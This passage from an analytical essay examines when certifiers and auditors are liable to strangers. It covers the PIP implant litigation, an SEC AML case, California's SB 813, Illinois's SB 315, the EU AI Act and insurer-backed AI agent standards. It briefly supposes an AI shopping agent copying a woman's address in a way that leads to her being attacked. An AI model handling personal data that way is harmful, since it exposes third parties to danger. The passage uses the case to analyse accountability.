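In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants, had been filling many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Before PIP could sell the implants, EU law required a notified body, a certifier approved by a government, to assess its quality system. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. PIP went into liquidation, so women with the implants could expect little compensation from it, and many sued TÜV Rheinland.

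A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. It had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit, but had not inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies assess medical devices to protect the people who use them. In *Caparo*, by contrast, the person suing was outside the purpose of the audit. However, the court held that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not meet the rules. National law determines whether a patient can claim damages if they fail to do so.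 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015, but France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that PIP deceived it.

So a verifier may owe a duty to strangers if the law requires the check for their protection, but winning compensation can take a decade, and the outcome can depend on the country. The duty to investigate warning signs makes sense, since Arian's consultants and Deutsche Bank's compliance staff both saw signs that their firms did too little about. But if the duty begins only when there is evidence of a problem, a verifier that looks less closely will find less evidence and may have less duty to investigate.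 Regulators can reduce the incentive to look less closely by requiring a minimum number of unannounced checks. Agent verifiers could at least investigate every complaint from a merchant and record the result.

Courts have also generally been more willing to compensate strangers for physical injuries than for lost money. Cardozo accepted that a manufacturer that carelessly makes a dangerous product can be liable to people it never dealt with, but he would not extend this liability to careless statements. On this view, the woman whose address the agent copied has a better claim than the theatre. She would still have to show that the verifier should have foreseen what happened to her, even though it also depended on what the operator, the theatre and her attacker did.

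### Claiming to have checked

A firm can also get into trouble for misdescribing its checks, even if nobody required it to make them. From October 2018 to January 2022 the American investment adviser Navy Capital told investors in its funds that it voluntarily followed strict AML procedures. The law did not yet require such advisers to have an AML programme. Navy Capital promised, among other things, to verify who really owned each investor before accepting its money, but it accepted money without doing so, according to DLA Piper's *SEC actions signal warning to investment advisers over-promising on AML* (2025).

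The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also found that Navy Capital did not look into reported police suspicions about one foreign investor or resolve contradictory documents about ownership, according to National Law Review's *SEC Charges Navy Capital in AML Failures* (2025). The firm took money from bank accounts that were not in the investor's name, and from investors that had declared no assets. A foreign court eventually froze the assets of one of its investors, according to Westfair Online. In January 2025 Navy Capital agreed to a censure and a $150,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

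The SEC argued that Navy Capital had misled the other investors about the risk they were taking. Suppose a pension fund joins an investment fund alongside a suspected money launderer. If the authorities freeze that investor's assets, the investment fund may have trouble selling investments or paying people out. The pension fund might have stayed away if it had known that nobody had checked that investor.

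Navy Capital's case was narrower than Danske's guilty plea, which also concerned false assurances about customer checks. Navy Capital broke a rule that covers investment funds, so its case does not directly bind merchants or agent verifiers. But American law forbids deceptive claims by businesses generally, so the lesson probably carries over. If the theatre advertises that it admits only verified agents but turns off the check on busy nights, it has made a false promise to its customers. A theatre that had promised nothing might be in a better legal position after the same incident.

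That could discourage firms from describing their checks at all, but a better response is to describe them precisely. The theatre can keep a promise to confirm which company operates each agent, but not a promise that all agents on its site are safe.

### SB 813 and the certificate as a defence

In March 2025 a California bill, SB 813, offered AI companies a strong reason to get certified. The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the defence would have protected the developer and the businesses and people who used the system.

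The committee's staff gave the example of a company that puts certified software into its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer, and the certifier's only penalty would have been losing its designation. A coalition of advocacy groups added that the protection from liability would have continued even after the state had begun removing the certifier.

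The controls on certifiers were also weak. Each applicant would have audited its own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have modified the applicant's plan. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, expected only a handful of bodies to qualify, including itself. It was therefore asking for a law that would have created demand for its own services, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

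Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could update their standards faster. In *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation liked the bill's voluntary design and predictability but warned against deciding too early who should certify. Industry groups objected despite the offer of protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the bill kept companies out of the certifying bodies.

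In response to the criticism, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The change also removed deployers' protection. The presumption would have helped developers much less than it might seem, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill by 10 votes to 0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

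The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back in 2026 with a different type of legal protection. In January 2026 the Senate passed a version that would have set up a state AI commission, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. The final text, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates no commission and offers almost no legal protection.

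The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which companies are not required to use. These organizations must have suitable experts and be free of control by the companies they assess. Those companies may pay them at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for reasons that include misleading audit reports and conflicts of interest.

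In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The new law mostly confirms what the Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025, that courts could already consider whether a company complied with good standards. A certificate may help a careful developer persuade a jury, but the jury can still find the developer careless. The certificate's main value is therefore commercial and depends on whether buyers ask for it.

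Other proposals are at earlier stages. In April 2026 Virginia's governor signed a law that only tells a state commission to evaluate a framework for such verifiers (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut's legislature then passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, Fathom reports. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June that names independent verification organisations, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. They later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom says would build a market of verifiers for the most advanced models. Neither federal proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. All these accounts come from the idea's main promoter, so they may make it seem to have more momentum than it does.

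### Audits without a shield: Illinois and the EU

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, takes a different approach: it requires an audit and gives developers nothing in return. From 1 January 2028, the largest developers of advanced AI models, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety requirements, which include following its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks.

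Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The report must describe any material failures to comply, the auditor's methods, the information the auditor saw, and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted copy to the state.

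The Illinois rules on fees and financial interests would not have stopped what happened to PwC's report, because PwC's client could object to a draft without owning PwC or tying the fee to the result. The law does not require auditors to log the changes that developers request. State officials see a report that the developer has redacted, though the developer must justify the redactions. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents. That may be necessary to protect valuable model files, but it leaves less evidence if someone later questions the audit.

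Under Illinois's AI safety law, a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For the smallest developer the rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalties apply to developers, so the Act does not directly penalize an auditor who approves a bad one.

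An injured person cannot sue for a breach of SB 315, but the Act preserves every right and remedy under other law. A clean audit does not protect a developer from a negligence claim. The published audit could help the injured person by showing that the developer knew about a weakness and did not fix it. Developers may respond by pressing for blander reports.

There may be few auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. If three firms end up auditing every large developer, each will depend heavily on a few clients, and a bad auditor will be hard to replace.

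Like the implant rules, the EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on notified bodies, which assess some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Under Article 33, a notified body may subcontract part of the work only if the system's provider agrees. It must make sure that the subcontractor meets the Act's standards for notified bodies, and it takes full responsibility for the subcontractor's work. Most shopping agents would probably never need such an assessment.

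Under Article 33 of the AI Act, a certifier that hires a laboratory cannot answer the authorities by blaming the laboratory for skipped tests. The EU's AML Regulation similarly makes a bank liable for work it outsources. But the AI Act does not settle whether an injured person can sue the certifier. National courts will probably decide that, as they did for the women with PIP implants. The Act does generally require these certifiers, which it calls notified bodies, to carry liability insurance, so a person who wins a claim has a better chance of being paid.

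### When the insurer sets the standard

A verifier that has to pay for the failures it misses should check more carefully. That is the idea behind AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor examines the operator's controls and, unlike for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, testers also try to make the agent misbehave. The company links the results to insurance against losses that the agent causes.

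One good precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which American fire insurers backed from the 1890s to test electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. An insurer also sees claims from many customers, so it can notice when one popular AI model or tool keeps causing the same problem, while a single merchant would see only its own case.

But an insurer has a financial reason to prevent losses only up to its policy limit. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and its policy pays up to $1 million. Additional testing would cost $20,000 and halve the risk. That would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $5,000, so it has no financial reason to insist on the test. With a $10 million limit, it would save the full $50,000. A merchant that sees an insured agent should ask how much the policy pays, since a $1 million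 limit gives the insurer much less reason to prevent rare disasters than common small losses.

It also matters who bears the losses. If the company that sets the standard sells policies for another insurer on commission, it gains from every sale and may lose little when an AI agent fails. It then has a reason to set an easy standard that brings in more customers, just as auditors have a reason to go easy on the firms that pay them. The insurer that bears the losses has a strong reason to object, but the arrangement works only if that insurer examines the standard and the results itself.

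Another conflict arises after an accident. Liability insurance usually pays only if the operator is legally at fault, so when the theatre claims its $20,000, the insurer will want to show that the agent did nothing wrong or that the theatre's own security was to blame. If the insurer had also certified the agent, it would be defending its own check too, and would be reluctant to publish a test result showing that it knew about the flaw. A separate auditor, required to keep its test records and give them to the injured party on request, would reduce this problem.

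Insurers could also face many claims at once if thousands of agents use the same model and it develops a fault. They protect themselves by excluding such events or limiting their total payments, and the people harmed would then share whatever remained. On balance, though, an insurer's willingness to risk its own money is a better sign that an agent can be trusted than a certificate from a company that loses nothing when it is wrong. Merchants can learn more from the coverage by asking for a copy of the policy, including its exclusions.

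### Should a certificate protect its holder?

One argument for a safe harbour is that without legal protection, developers may avoid careful audits, which can take hundreds of hours and reveal embarrassing flaws. A safe harbour also lets a company know in advance what it must do, whereas in a negligence lawsuit it finds out only afterwards, when a jury decides what would have been reasonable. Small companies might gain the most, because a single lawsuit could ruin them even if they won.

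Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent when the company cannot pay. If a start-up has $1 million and its agent could cause $50 million of harm, the last $49 million does not affect its decisions. An audit might change its behaviour more than the threat of a claim it could not pay. But this is an argument for audits, and Illinois has shown that a state can require them without taking away anyone's right to sue, at least for very large developers.

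The main argument against a safe harbour is that it can leave the victim with the loss. The developer chose the verifier and the theatre chose to admit the agent, but the woman whose address the agent copied had no say in either decision. If a complete defence had covered her claim, she would have borne the whole cost of a mistake by people who had profited from the transaction. The verifier might lose its designation, but that would not cover the cost of her moving house again.

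A complete defence would also weaken the incentive to fix problems found after certification. The Judiciary Committee's staff feared that businesses using a certified system would be better off not examining it, because knowing about a danger could later help to prove intentional misconduct. They also expected verifiers to compete by lowering their standards. Repeated recertification would help a little, but a developer would still save money by doing nothing between checks.

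The table compares the rules. Its last column concerns claims by people who were hurt, which AML rules mostly do not address.

| Rule | What a good check does for the firm that relies on it or holds the certificate | What it does to an injured person's claim |
|---|---|---|
| FATF and EU reliance rules | The relying firm stays responsible to its regulator | Leaves it to general law |
| US bank identification rule | By implication, the relying bank does not answer to its regulator for the other institution's mistake | Leaves it to general law |
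| SB 813 as proposed in March 2025 | Protects developers, deployers and users of a certified system from lawsuits | Defeats it unless the misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813 as amended in spring 2025 | A court presumes that the developer took due care | The person must produce evidence of carelessness |
| SB 813 as enacted | Counts as evidence in the developer's favour | A court weighs it with the other evidence |
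| Illinois SB 315 | Meets a legal duty, with no immunity | Leaves existing rights as they were |
| EU AI Act | Lets the provider sell certain high-risk systems | Mostly leaves it to national law |

The first version of SB 813 went much further than the most lenient AML rule. That rule protects a bank only from its regulator, and only when the bank relies on a supervised institution's identity checks. The first version of SB 813 would have barred injured people from suing over nearly every kind of carelessness if a private body that no one closely supervised had vouched for the developer. The enacted version is much closer to the AML position. It lets a developer use a good check as evidence, but the developer remains responsible.

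Legislators who still want a stronger reward could choose one whose cost does not fall on strangers. They could reduce fines for certified companies, or protect them from punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the cost of the harm. They could also let a certificate replace the developer's liability, but only if the verifier or its insurer agreed to pay injured people the same amount. The woman could then sue someone able to pay, and merchants could judge from the price of that promise how risky the verifier thought the agent was. If no verifier would make the promise at a reasonable price, legislators would have a good reason not to give the developer immunity based on a certificate.
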